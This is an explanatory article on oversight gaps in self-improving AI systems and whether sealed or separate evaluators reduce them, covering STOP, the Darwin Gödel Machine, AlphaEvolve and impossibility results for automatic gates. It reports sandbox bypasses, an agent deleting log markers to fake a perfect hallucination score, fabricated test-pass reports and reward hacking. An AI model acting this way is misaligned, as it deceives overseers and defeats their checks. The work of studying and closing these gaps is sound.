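# Oversight gaps in self-improving AI systems and whether separate evaluators reduce them

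## What is a self-improving AI system, and what can its overseers fail to check?

A self-improving AI system proposes changes to itself or to its successor, and the accepted changes shape the next round of proposals. Marvin Minsky and Irving John Good both wrote about such machines in 1966. In the 2000s the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber formalized the idea as the Gödel machine, a hypothetical program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite will help. Engineers have since built systems that don't require a proof. A large language model writes the change, a set of tests or some other judge scores the result, and the system builds on the versions that scored well. Most of these systems leave the model unchanged and edit its *harness*, meaning the prompts, notes, tools and rules around it.

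The people responsible for such a system, its overseers, cannot read everything it changes. They rely on checks, and each check covers only some properties.

### The loop

Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, divide a round of improvement into diagnosing a limitation, generating candidate revisions, evaluating them and implementing the accepted ones. They call the process recursive when the system can put its own improvement procedure through the same stages. Stripped down, the loop runs as follows:

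1. A *proposer*, usually a language model, reads the current version and some record of its performance, and writes a change.
2. An *evaluator* judges the changed version. It may be a test suite, another model, a person or an organisation.
3. The system accepts or rejects the change. An evaluator whose verdict settles this is a *gate*.
4. The next round starts from the versions that the system kept.

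A gate that accepts or rejects a system's changes can detect every fault and still leave a faulty system in operation, unless someone has decided in advance what runs after a rejection. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which a language model proposes two new programs per round. The gate tests both along with the current program, and the system picks among those that pass. If none passes, a common rule keeps the current program, even though it has just failed. The researchers gave two language models 42 failing programs each to repair, and in 14 of the 84 cases the gate rejected every option. In all 14, keeping the current program left unsafe code running, while going back to the original program restored safety.

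### What can change, and who can check it

Different parts of a system call for different inspectors.

| What changes | Who could check it | What is easy to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and stored notes | Anyone who can read them | How a given model will act on the wording |
| Tools and program code | Programmers, test suites | Behaviour that no test exercises |
| Training data | Auditors who sample it, automatic filters | Rare examples, and the combined effect of many harmless ones |
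| Model weights | Testers who observe behaviour | Behaviour that the tests never trigger |
| Tests, logs and rollback rules | Someone outside the loop | Errors in every later verdict |

The changes in the first four rows get progressively harder for a person to read. A person can read a changed prompt in a minute but can't read changed weights that way, and Pu and colleagues cite work in which even benign further training weakened a model's safety behaviour. The last row describes a different kind of problem. Pu and colleagues argue that if a system can revise its own auditing or rollback procedures, later revisions may undermine oversight itself, because the overseers would be relying on procedures that the system had changed.

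### STOP

The Self-Taught Optimizer, or STOP, is an early demonstration with a modern language model. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, started from a short program, the "improver", which asks a language model for better versions of a piece of code and returns the version with the highest score. They then handed the improver its own source code as the thing to improve. An improver *I* earned the average score of the solutions that it produced on a set *D* of practice tasks:

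û(*I*) = (1/|*D*|) Σ *u*(*I*(*u*, *s*, *L*))

Here *s* is a starting solution to a task, *u* is the function that scores solutions, and *L* is the language model. The main practice task was learning parity with noise, in which a program is given labelled strings of bits, some with wrong labels, and must work out which bits determine the label.

With GPT-4 as the language model, average performance on new instances rose over one to three rounds. It fell with the weaker GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, and only 12% of the GPT-3.5 runs gained 3% or more. One improver that GPT-4 had refined on the parity task also beat the original on five tasks it had not been refined on. The score rose from 21.2% to 75.1% on 3-SAT, a standard problem in logic, but only from 20.6% to 22.1% on a quadratic assignment problem.

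Zelikman and colleagues wrote the scoring function and showed the system a description that included its essential source code, because a description only in English led to fewer substantial improvements. The system could not rewrite that function, but it could rewrite the code that called it, including the setting that ran each candidate in a sandbox, a restricted environment meant to limit damage. Of 10,000 improvements generated with GPT-4, 0.42% appeared to bypass the sandbox. A written warning made no significant difference (0.46%). The reason given in the model's comments was efficiency or something similar.

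Two other faults occurred without any tampering with the sandbox. When the researchers did not strictly enforce limits on computation, programs that ignored the limits scored better, so the improver selected them. A bug in the scoring code also let a program return its predictions in an array of the wrong shape, which produced an "accuracy" of over 1000%. A person would notice that number at once, but an error of the same kind that raised a score from 61% to 70% would look like progress.

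### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced Schmidhuber's proofs with experiments. It describes a coding agent, a program that uses a language model to read, write and run code, that edits its own Python source. In each round, the system samples an earlier version of the agent from an archive, favouring versions with high scores and few offspring. That version reads the logs of its own test attempts, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The underlying language models do not change.

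The scores came from two public collections of programming tasks: SWE-bench, which consists of repairs to existing software, and Polyglot, which consists of exercises in several programming languages. After 80 rounds, the best agent had improved from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench and, in a separate run, from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot. Some of the gain was general, since the agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which had played no part in its evolution. But the Polyglot run used a sample of 50 tasks to guide its search, and the score on that sample had reached 38.0%, about seven points higher than on the full collection. A *proxy score* is the number an evaluator computes in place of what the overseers care about. *True performance* is how well the system does on the thing itself, measured outside the loop where possible. Even the full Polyglot score is a proxy for programming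 ability, but comparing the sample score with it already shows that a proxy can overstate performance.

The system had limited ways to reach its scorer. It could not edit the code that kept the archive and chose the parents, and the agent did not receive the results of the official Polyglot tests while solving the tasks. The researchers reported no tampering on these benchmarks. They then tried a different goal.

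When given a very long input, the frozen model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sometimes wrote out in ordinary text a command to run tests and a report that they had all passed, without running anything. Zhang and colleagues asked the Darwin Gödel Machine to fix this. To measure the problem, they had the agent's code log special markers whenever it actually used a tool. A checking function then searched the model's ordinary text for the same markers, because a marker there meant that the model was imitating a tool call. The score, averaged over three tasks, ran from 0 to 2, with up to one point for not imitating tool calls and another for using tools in every call. The system could not see the checking functions.

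Over 150 rounds, one version reached 1.67 through real but partial remedies. Its lineage had tried, for example, stripping invented tool results out of the text. Another version reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications. It had removed the logging of the markers, despite an explicit instruction to leave them alone. The detector found no markers and therefore reported no hallucination, although the model was still hallucinating as before.

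The system changed the log that the detector read, which came from code the system could edit, but not the detector itself. Hiding the checking functions helped somewhat, since Zhang and colleagues saw this kind of gaming more often when the functions were visible. They give no rates for either condition, and a single run scored on three tasks could not provide reliable ones. The case shows that a hidden, human-written check can fail this way, but not how often it does.

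One of several successors, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, evaluates an agent partly by how promising its descendants are, according to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026).

### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve mostly improves programs other than itself. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes how the user defines success by writing a function called `evaluate`, which gives a candidate program one or more scores. The user also marks the blocks of code that the system may rewrite. Gemini language models propose edits to those blocks, and the system runs `evaluate` on each result. It stores promising programs in a database and uses them to build the next prompts.

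AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best, 49, had stood for 56 years. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, it matched the best known construction in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. AlphaEvolve has also improved technology it depends on, by speeding up the training of the language model that drives it and simplifying a circuit in the Google chips that run such models. A year later, Google DeepMind, reporting on its own product in *AlphaEvolve* (2026), called it a regular tool for designing the next generation of those chips.

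AlphaEvolve changes only the marked blocks from round to round and leaves the scoring code fixed. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), an account by mathematicians who used the system, calls this separation crucial and adds that AlphaEvolve optimises whatever the scoring code measures. For matrix multiplication, the measure is almost fully reliable. The evaluator rounds every entry of a candidate solution to the nearest whole or half number, so a method that is only approximately right cannot pass as exact.

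Looser measures are less reliable. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes using AlphaEvolve to design probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. The evolved programs improved less on separate test data than their scores during the search had indicated. The researchers also encountered reward hacking, meaning a high score earned by unintended means, and reduced it by changing the metric to count a missing response as a failure. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) says that users of this family of systems must design an "unhackable evaluator" by hand, citing earlier experience of language models exploiting corner cases. A system that cannot edit its scorer can therefore still exploit omissions in it.

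### The oversight gap

The *oversight gap* is the set of changes a system can make that matter to its overseers but that their checks would not reveal. It depends on what the system can do, what the overseers care about, and how good the checks are, so it can widen while the checks stay the same, as when a coding agent gains access to the internet.

Pu and colleagues recount an experiment by Franziska Roesner and Tadayoshi Kohno on Hyperagents, a system that can edit its own improvement procedure. Some of its practice tasks used self-signed security certificates, which a careful program would refuse. In response, the system added a standing instruction to skip certificate verification, which checks that a program is connected to the right server. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on ordinary tasks, even after further evolution on clean ones, and a score that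 counts completed tasks does not detect this.

Individual verdicts can be wrong in two ways. A *false acceptance* is the approval of a change that is harmful or no improvement, as with the removed markers and the thousand-per-cent accuracy. A *false rejection* is the refusal of a real improvement. This slows progress and leaves known faults in place for longer, and it is harder to notice because nobody runs the rejected version.

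Whether a rejection is false also depends on how far ahead one looks. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent on SWE-bench descended from two versions that scored lower than their own parents. A gate that required a higher score at every step would have rejected both, which would have been correct based on their scores at the time but a mistake given the agent that later descended from them. Tightening a gate to prevent false acceptances is likely to cause more rejections of this kind.

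A system may have a wide oversight gap and still make no false acceptances for a long time, because none of its proposals has yet been harmful. Zhang and colleagues found no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour in the agents that the Darwin Gödel Machine produced, but this finding is limited to what they could detect by monitoring performance and code changes.

### Five kinds of independence

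Using a separate evaluator is the natural answer to these problems. An evaluator can be separate in at least five ways, and it may be separate in only some of them.

One is who writes the tests. People wrote the scorers in all three loops above. A system that writes its own tests can make them easier, deliberately or not, and Pu and colleagues warn that once a system revises its evaluation criteria, its score may rise only because the criteria changed.

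Tests also differ in how much of them the system has access to. STOP had a description of its scorer, whereas Zhang and colleagues hid their hallucination detector. A *sealed test* is one that the system cannot write, read or edit.

Evaluators also differ in the evidence they use. A *transcript judge* is a separate model that judges from the system's files and reports, without access to outcomes in the world. An *outcome evaluator* measures results directly, without relying on the system's reports. The hallucination detector was a simple program rather than a model, but it had a transcript judge's weakness because all its information came from a log that the system controlled. AlphaEvolve's evaluator runs the candidate program and scores the result, which leaves less room for a false report.

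An evaluator may also share a model or training data with the system it evaluates. The two may then overlook the same things, in which case the evaluator would add little. This problem hardly arose in these three loops because their main scorers were ordinary programs, but it could easily arise when a language model does the grading. AlphaEvolve lets users add language-model calls that grade qualities such as simplicity, and the Darwin Gödel Machine evolved agents that use a second model to pick the best of several attempts.

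The last kind is the power to block a change, and the three systems differ widely in this. In STOP, the code that picks the winning candidate is part of the improver, so each new version selects its successor by rules it may have rewritten, and no outside step confirms that the new improver beats the old one. The Darwin Gödel Machine adds a version to its archive if it compiles and can still edit code, even if its benchmark score is poor. The score mainly affects the version's chances of becoming a parent. AlphaEvolve comes closest to having this power, because its users can have it discard any program that fails a stated criterion.

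One of these kinds of independence cannot make up for the lack of another. The hallucination detector was written by people, was hidden from the system and shared no model with it, and its verdict fed directly into selection. It still failed because it lacked independent evidence.

### Reduction and relocation

Suppose that overseers run the same self-improving system twice for the same number of rounds, once with their existing checks and once with a separate evaluator added. In each run, count the harmful changes that take effect without anyone detecting them. Call the count *U*, and split it into two parts:

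*U* = *U*(inside) + *U*(outside)

*U*(inside) counts the undetected harmful changes in the properties that the new evaluator examines, and *U*(outside) counts those everywhere else.

A *reduction* means that *U* falls, so fewer harmful changes go undetected overall. A *relocation* means that *U*(inside) falls while *U*(outside) rises. Both happen when the fall inside is larger than the rise outside, in which case the evaluator has moved part of the problem but still left the overseers better off. If the fall inside is smaller, the overseers are worse off even though their record looks better. A plain count gives the same weight to a leaked password and a slightly worse search tool, so a serious comparison would weight each change by the damage it does.

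The outside part might grow for at least two reasons. First, a proposer under pressure to raise a score keeps searching when a gate blocks one route, and the only routes left are those the gate does not cover. Second, overseers who trust the new evaluator may stop reading code changes they used to read, letting through any harm that only their reading would have caught.

"Outside" includes properties that nobody measures, such as the certificate check in the Hyperagents experiment, as well as the evaluator and its sources of evidence, such as the removed markers. It also includes later rounds, because a change that does no harm today can remove something that a future version will need.

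The evaluator's own statistics don't show any of this. A rising number of blocked changes is equally consistent with a reduction and a relocation, because both predict improvement in whatever the evaluator checks. The central question is therefore whether adding an evaluator with a given mix of the five kinds of independence lowers *U* as a whole, or only the part of it that the evaluator can see.

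## Can any automatic gate guarantee that it accepts only real improvements?

A gate that accepted every real improvement and nothing else would reduce *U*, the count of undetected harmful changes, to zero, leaving nothing to relocate. Schmidhuber (2003) came closest to designing such a gate in *Gödel Machines*, by requiring proof that each change is an improvement. Later results in computability theory, the study of what programs can and cannot compute, show how close any automatic gate can come to this goal.

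### The Gödel machine

The Gödel machine starts with two programs. One interacts with the outside world, using any ordinary learning method. The other searches for proofs, using axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's initial code, the environment and a utility function. The utility is typically the expected total reward over the machine's remaining lifetime.

The proof searcher produces pairs, each consisting of a replacement program and an attempted proof. It keeps going until it proves a statement of this form, the "target theorem":

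utility of switching to the replacement now > utility of carrying on with the current program

The machine then runs the replacement, which may rewrite any of the software, including the proof searcher.

The right-hand side is hard to exceed because carrying on includes searching for better replacements. A proof of the target theorem therefore shows that switching now beats waiting for anything the searcher might find later. Schmidhuber concludes from this that every change the machine makes is globally optimal, provided the axioms are consistent. The machine only needs to determine which utility is larger, without calculating either. For example, doubling the speed of a subroutine is almost certainly worth the moment the edit takes.

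But Schmidhuber's Gödel machine must pass over every improvement whose value it cannot prove. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system containing arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and Schmidhuber accepts that in some environments the machine would never prove a target theorem. He replies that humans can't do much without a proof either. This understates what people do without proofs, since engineers routinely adopt changes based on tests, as does the Darwin Gödel Machine.

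The guarantee also covers only what the axioms specify. Rewards arrive as inputs, and in one of Schmidhuber's examples an axiom adds three to the total reward whenever two particular input bits are both 1. A rewrite that provably makes such inputs more frequent counts as an improvement, whatever its other effects.

### The Löbian obstacle

Suppose a parent agent acts only on proofs and is considering a successor that does too, using the same proof system. The successor will meet situations that the parent can't foresee, so the parent can't check its future actions one by one. Instead, it must prove in general that whatever the successor proves to be safe is safe. But since both use the same proof system, the parent would be proving that its own proofs are trustworthy. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff explained in a 2013 draft why the straightforward way to do this fails. They called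 the difficulty the Löbian obstacle, after a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

Löb's theorem states that if a system can prove "if the system can prove *p*, then *p* is true", then it can already prove *p*. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) illustrates this with the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unproved conjecture in number theory. A system that could prove the harmless-looking statement "if the Riemann Hypothesis is provable, then it is true" could also prove the hypothesis itself. If the hypothesis were false, the system could then prove something false. A system that could prove the same kind of statement for every *p* could prove every statement, including 0 = 1.

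An agent can prove that its own proof of a conclusion would be trustworthy only if it can already prove that conclusion, which doesn't help it judge a successor's unforeseen decisions. It could choose a successor with a weaker proof system, since a stronger system can often prove that a weaker one is sound, but each generation would then be able to prove less than the last.

The Gödel machine seems exposed to this problem whenever a rewrite leaves a proof searcher in place, because the value of the rewrite then depends on which later rewrites that searcher accepts. Schmidhuber argues that a proof of the target theorem automatically covers all the later self-modifications that the present one affects. He is right if the machine finds such a proof, but Löb's theorem casts doubt on whether it can.

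Logicians have since found ways around parts of the obstacle. *Working through a small tiling result* (Payor, 2025) suggests that a parent can approve a similar successor by proving that safety proofs will exist in the future, instead of proving safety directly. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) argues that several standard logics of knowledge and belief run into the obstacle, and offers two replacements that avoid it. Capping the length of proofs doesn't remove the obstacle by itself, because Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of bounded length. These results concern agents that reason by proof; a gate that runs tests doesn't have to prove its own soundness, but it has other limits.

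### A program that defeats its gate

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) considers any gate that is an ordinary program and always finishes with a verdict. The gate could be a test suite, an automated reviewer or a reward model (a model trained to score outputs). The current system is a program *p*, and a proposed update is another program *q*. A function *J* gives each program its true score, and there may be no program that can compute *J*. The gate *V*(*p*, *q*) returns 1 to accept the update and 0 to reject it.

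- The gate is *sound* if *V*(*p*, *q*) = 1 always implies *J*(*q*) > *J*(*p*). A sound gate makes no false acceptances.
- The gate is *complete* if *J*(*q*) > *J*(*p*) always implies *V*(*p*, *q*) = 1. A complete gate makes no false rejections.

Their first theorem is that no gate can be both sound and complete, even for a very simple score. Let *J*(*p*) be 1 if the program *p*, run on the input 0, eventually stops and outputs 1, and let it be 0 otherwise. Now suppose that a gate *V* is both sound and complete.

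1. Take a current program *p* that simply outputs 0, so that *J*(*p*) = 0.
2. Write a candidate *q* that contains a copy of the gate. On the input 0, *q* first computes *V*(*p*, *q*), the gate's verdict on *q* itself.
3. If the verdict is "accept", *q* outputs 0. If the verdict is "reject", *q* outputs 1.
4. If the gate accepts *q*, then *J*(*q*) = 0, which is no better than *p*, and the gate is not sound.
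5. If the gate rejects *q*, then *J*(*q*) = 1, which is a real improvement, and the gate is not complete.

In step 2, *q* needs access to its own code so that it can give that code to the gate. Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result, guarantees that such programs exist. Since the gate always finishes, *q* does too.

In this example, *q* is merely useless once accepted. If the score had three or more levels, *q* could be worse than *p* when accepted and better when rejected, and the same argument would apply. Moser and colleagues also provide a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

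### How close this is to Rice's theorem

Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no program can decide, for every program, whether that program has a given property of behaviour, meaning a property of which outputs it gives for which inputs. The only exceptions are properties that all programs have or that none has. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) points out in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that the theorem doesn't apply to features of a program's description, such as whether it has at most 100 states, because a checker can count them.

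The proof relies on the halting problem. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program behaves safely, and a program that never responds does not count as safe. For any program *M*, we can write a second program that first runs *M* and then, if *M* finishes, behaves safely. The second program is safe exactly when *M* finishes, so we could use the checker to determine whether *M* finishes. Alan Turing proved that no program can determine this for every *M*.

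For a fixed *p*, "scores higher than *p*" is a property of a program's behaviour, and Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their first theorem is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. Their proof adds an explicit program on which the gate fails, a formal counterpart to a proposer that exploits its evaluator. The same construction covers variations on the gate that might seem to avoid the problem.

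### Searching, randomising, hiding and remembering

Moser and colleagues also show that no program can be guaranteed to find a real improvement whenever the proposer offers one, even if it can read the proposer's code. This might have been enough for overseers, without a verdict on every candidate. In the construction, the proposer first offers a candidate *q* and then only copies of *p*. When run, *q* works out which item the searching program would pick from this list. If the pick is *q*, then *q* outputs 0 and is worthless. Otherwise *q* outputs 1 and is the only improvement on the list.

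A gate that flips coins cannot give the right answer with probability at least 2/3 for every pair of programs, even though *q* cannot predict its verdict. Suppose such a gate existed. Because it always finishes, only finitely many sequences of coin flips matter for any one pair. An ordinary program could try them all, calculate the exact probability of acceptance, and accept when it is at least 1/2. That program would be a sound and complete gate that flips no coins, which the first theorem rules out.

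Hiding the gate's code prevents a proposer from building *q*, but *q* still exists, so the guarantee fails. Secrecy remains useful against a proposer that would otherwise exploit the gate, but it becomes less effective over time because each verdict helps the proposer predict the next. Giving the gate memory changes only which candidate defeats it, because in each state the gate can reach, it acts as a gate without memory, and some *q* defeats it.

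Moser and colleagues extend the argument to pipelines in which one model proposes changes and another reviews them, since a single program can simulate the whole pipeline. Separating the evaluator is therefore not enough to restore the guarantee.

### What a gate can still guarantee

A gate can easily be sound by rejecting everything, or complete by accepting everything. A more useful sound gate accepts *q* only if it comes with a valid proof that *J*(*q*) > *J*(*p*), as in the Gödel machine. Such a gate misses infinitely many real improvements. A program could list all the pairs of *p* and *q* that the gate would accept. No program can list all the real improvements, because confirming that *p* scores 0 may require confirming that *p* runs forever. If the gate missed only finitely many improvements, adding them to the list of accepted pairs would give a list of all real improvements, which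 no program can produce.

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, replace the proof with a statistical test on fresh data. Each candidate that reaches the test uses part of a fixed error budget, say 5%, and the total used never exceeds that budget. If each test is valid, the chance that the gate *ever* accepts a non-improvement is at most 5%, however long the run. The guarantee requires a fixed measure of improvement and an evaluator that can't be bypassed or rewritten by accepted changes. It doesn't ensure that the system finds improvements, since a gate that rejected everything would satisfy it. Because the guarantee limits only false acceptances, it doesn't contradict the result on coin-flipping gates, which concerns gates that limit false rejections as well.

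Moser and colleagues limit the evaluation to recover both properties. Their bounded score *J*_T(*p*) is 1 if *p* outputs 1 within *T* steps, and 0 otherwise. The searching program considers at most *B* proposals, with a time limit on generating each one. It runs each candidate for at most *T* steps and returns the first that scores higher than *p*. This procedure always finishes, and any candidate it returns has a higher bounded score than *p*. If all the proposals arrive in time and at least one scores higher, the procedure always returns a candidate.

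The self-defeating candidate fails here because it would have to run the whole search inside itself. The search spends up to *T* steps on each candidate, so it takes more than *T* steps in total, and the self-defeating candidate runs out of time and scores 0.

Moser and colleagues prove a similar result for agents acting in a finite environment whose probabilities are computable fractions. The exact calculation covers every possible history, and the number of histories can grow exponentially. With ten possible observations at each of 20 steps, there are up to 10²⁰ histories. A practical evaluator would have to sample them, so its guarantee would be statistical.

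### A falling system with a rising score

The recovered guarantee applies to the bounded score, which is a proxy for true performance. Moser and colleagues show that a series of updates can raise this score in every round while true performance falls.

Suppose a program is tested on six tasks. Its true performance is the number it eventually gets right, and its bounded score is the number it gets right within a time limit. The first version gets all six right, but never within the limit. Each update lets the program solve one more task in time but leaves it unable to solve one of the other slow tasks at all, so the bounded score rises by one while true performance falls by one.

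| Version | Right, in time | Right, too late | Wrong | Bounded score | True performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *p*₀ | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| *p*₁ | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| *p*₂ | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| *p*₃ | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A gate that is sound and complete for the bounded score accepts all three updates. It makes no error by that score, but all three updates are harmful, and a system that could solve every task now solves half of them. No program in the sequence refers to itself, and the failure can occur without anyone trying to exploit the gate.

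The starting point is artificial. If a system that solves everything scored 0, its overseers would probably suspect the time limit, and overseers who need quick answers might not regard the change as a loss. A milder case is more plausible. A coding agent tested on repairs that must finish within ten minutes could raise its score by getting better at short repairs, even while losing the ability to do long ones.

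Moser and colleagues recommend occasional evaluations with a longer time limit, which would reveal the loss. It is an open question how fast the loss could grow if the proposer adapted to their timetable.

### How far the impossibility results reach

These worst-case results rule out a gate that is right about every possible program, but a gate could still be right about every program that a particular proposer writes. A candidate must contain or predict its gate to defeat it in the way the theorem describes. None of the failures in the STOP and Darwin Gödel Machine experiments required that. The array of the wrong shape exploited a bug in the scorer, and removing the log markers deprived the scorer of evidence. These failures are closer to the six-task example, which depends only on what the test leaves out, than to the self-referring program.

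Real computers are also finite. Schmidhuber noted that Rice's theorem concerns functions over infinite domains, while a machine with a limited life will deal with a limited number of events. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) apply the theorem to alignment in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. No program can decide for an arbitrary model whether its outputs meet a given standard of alignment. Designers can, however, build models from a finite set of operations already proved to meet it, and can require every model to halt. In a self-improving system, this would mean restricting what the proposer may write, so that the gate never receives an arbitrary program. The system would lose any improvement that the permitted operations cannot express.

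Gumbau Mezquita doubts that this solves the problem, because being able to check each finite configuration provides no guarantee that covers all the configurations self-modification might produce. Gumbau Mezquita also argues that a supervisor would not help, since any supervisor able to audit a general AI would itself be a general AI that needed auditing. The paper concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped evolving can have a lasting safety certificate.

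That conclusion is stronger than the theorems behind it. They rule out a single algorithm that certifies every system, but leave open whether people could design a particular system so that a chosen property provably survives each permitted change. A gate also doesn't have to settle the safety of all possible successors in advance, since it can examine each one as it arrives. Computation is the more serious difficulty because, as Gumbau Mezquita notes, checking even one finite system can require an impractical amount of it in the worst case.

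The theorems do not apply to gates that consult people, because such a gate is not simply a program. Moser and colleagues take this as a reason to base some decisions on something outside the loop. But this does not show that people decide well. A reviewer who saw only the bounded scores in the six-task example would also approve all three updates.

### Better search and wider acceptance

Even with a perfect gate, it can be unclear what a rising score means. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) distinguishes two possible causes. The system may more often find solutions that the verifier would have accepted before. Or a change in permissions or in the checking rule may let the verifier accept solutions to tasks for which it previously could accept none.

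Lu demonstrated the difference with small logic programs. In the larger version, eight inputs, each 0 or 1, feed into a tree of seven nodes, and each node combines two values with AND, OR or XOR (which gives 1 when exactly one value is 1). A repair program must choose operators that make the tree reproduce a target table of outputs. The verifier checks each candidate on every possible input, and when it rejects one, it returns an input that the candidate got wrong.

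When it can edit all seven nodes, the repair program can reach 3⁷ = 2,187 targets. Trying candidates in order took 1,094 verifier calls on average. A second method remembered the failed inputs and skipped any candidate that was wrong on one of them, which cut the average to 10.42 calls. Both methods solved all 2,187 targets. Across 36,864 paired runs on trees of two sizes, using the failed inputs reduced verifier calls without changing which targets could be solved. Computation fell by less than the number of calls did, because the second method still had to inspect the candidates it skipped.

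Permissions had the opposite effect. When the repair program could edit only the four nodes next to the inputs, it could reach only 3⁴ = 81 targets, however good its search was. A tree with four inputs shows why. Suppose the target is (*a* AND *b*) OR (*c* AND *d*) and the top node is permanently set to AND. When *a* = *b* = 1 and *c* = *d* = 0, the target output is 1. But AND, OR and XOR all output 0 when both inputs are 0, so the right-hand side of the tree gives 0, and the top node does too. The program can reach this target only with permission to edit the top node.

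Lu used no language model in these runs, and the fixed set of operators makes the tasks much simpler than repairs to real software. The reduction in verifier calls is therefore weak evidence about a system such as the Darwin Gödel Machine. The distinction between searching better and gaining access to new kinds of solution still applies to such a system, and a higher benchmark score alone cannot show which has happened. Overseers need to know this because a wider set of permitted changes requires a new argument that the verifier is still sound.

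Better search is harmless in the logic-program experiment because the verifier checks every input, but it can do harm when the verifier is incomplete. Lu gives the example of a function that looks up an item in a list of three and should return a default value for any position outside the list. The verifier tests only positions 0, 2, 3 and 4. A repair that handles positions beyond the end of the list but not negative ones passes all four tests, yet at position −1 it returns the last item instead of the default. A system that has become better at finding repairs that pass may reach this faulty one sooner, and so produce more false acceptances even though the gate is unchanged.

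## Does a test that the system cannot see or edit prevent bad changes?

The verifier that never tested position −1 would be even weaker if the system had chosen which positions to test. Sealing a test stops the system from choosing the test cases or fitting its changes to them, but it does not widen what the test covers. In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured how much sealing helps when a system improves itself over many rounds.

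### Agents that write their own tests

Guo and colleagues had language models write programs that play Atari video games. Each run started with a weak program and some tests, and lasted ten rounds. In every round, the model read the current program, the tests and their results, then submitted new versions of the program and tests. The tests gave the program a self-score from 0 to 1. To measure true performance, the researchers ran the final program through 30 complete games under conditions that the model could not observe. For example, the game might sometimes repeat the player's previous move instead of making the new one.

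Seven models each worked on five games with no gate in place. All 35 combinations ended with a self-score of at least 0.70, yet 15 of the final programs scored below random play. GPT-5.5's program for Seaquest, a submarine game, had a perfect self-score but scored 0 in the game, where random play averages 68.4. Six of the 15 were Pong programs that lost every point and scored −21, only slightly below the −20.7 for random play. Most of the other nine scored well below random play.

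Some models never found a good program, and others found one and then overwrote it. In one run on Breakout, a game in which a paddle bounces a ball to knock out bricks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's program reached a true score of 17.6, fell to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and finished at 12.2, while its self-score stayed near 1.00. The two scores can diverge without any attempt to cheat, because a model that misunderstands the game can build the same mistake into both the program and its tests.

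The problem also occurs in ordinary software. *TDD-Agent* (2026) describes a coding agent that writes tests along with its code and uses the results to revise the code. Most of the solutions that failed the project's held-out tests had passed the agent's own tests.

### How the sealed gate works

Guo and colleagues call their gate the Sealed Exogenous Acceptance Loop, or SEAL. The model still writes and uses its own tests, but they no longer decide which changes take effect. Instead, a fixed scoring program outside the model's control does the following:

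1. It runs the current program and the candidate on hidden game instances, which appear neither in the model's own tests nor in the final evaluation.
2. It averages the scores, giving *b* for the current program and *c* for the candidate.
3. It accepts the candidate if *c* ≥ *b* − max(*δ*, *ρ*|*b*|), where *δ* is a fixed allowance and *ρ* is a fraction of the current score.
4. It tells the model only "accept" or "reject". After a rejection, the system restores both the previous program and the previous tests.

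The allowance keeps the gate from rejecting a candidate over a small difference that may be random. If the current score were 14 and the allowance 10%, a candidate would need at least 12.6. The gate blocks clear declines but does not require improvement, so by design it accepts some candidates that are worse than the current version. Small declines could also add up, because each candidate is compared only with the version before it. Ten accepted declines of 10% would leave about 35% of the original score.

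### A limit on the system's own evidence

Suppose that a gate relies only on evidence the system can see, such as the results of its own tests. Let *P*₊ be the probability distribution of that evidence when a candidate is no worse than the current version, and *P*₋ the distribution when it is worse. If *α* is the gate's chance of a false rejection and *β* its chance of a false acceptance, then

*α* + *β* ≥ 1 − TV(*P*₊, *P*₋)

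The total variation distance (TV) is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. It is 0 if good and bad candidates produce identical evidence, and 1 if the evidence always distinguishes them.

The bound follows from the definitions. Let *A* be the set of observations on which the gate accepts. Then *α* = 1 − *P*₊(*A*) and *β* = *P*₋(*A*), so *α* + *β* = 1 − [*P*₊(*A*) − *P*₋(*A*)]. The difference in brackets cannot exceed the total variation distance.

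Suppose good candidates pass all the system's own tests 95% of the time and bad ones 85% of the time, and the gate's only information is whether a candidate passed. The distance is 0.10, so the two error rates must add up to at least 0.90. A gate that accepts every candidate that passes would wrongly reject 5% of the good ones and wrongly accept 85% of the bad ones. A real fix and the removal of the log markers could produce exactly the same result from the Darwin Gödel Machine's hallucination detector.

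The same inequality holds for a sealed gate, where the evidence is the sealed results. Sealing helps only if those results separate good candidates from bad ones better than the system's own tests do. Guo and colleagues also caution that the bound doesn't mean a system's own tests are worthless. The bound can't be calculated for a particular system until someone estimates the distance.

### Results on Breakout

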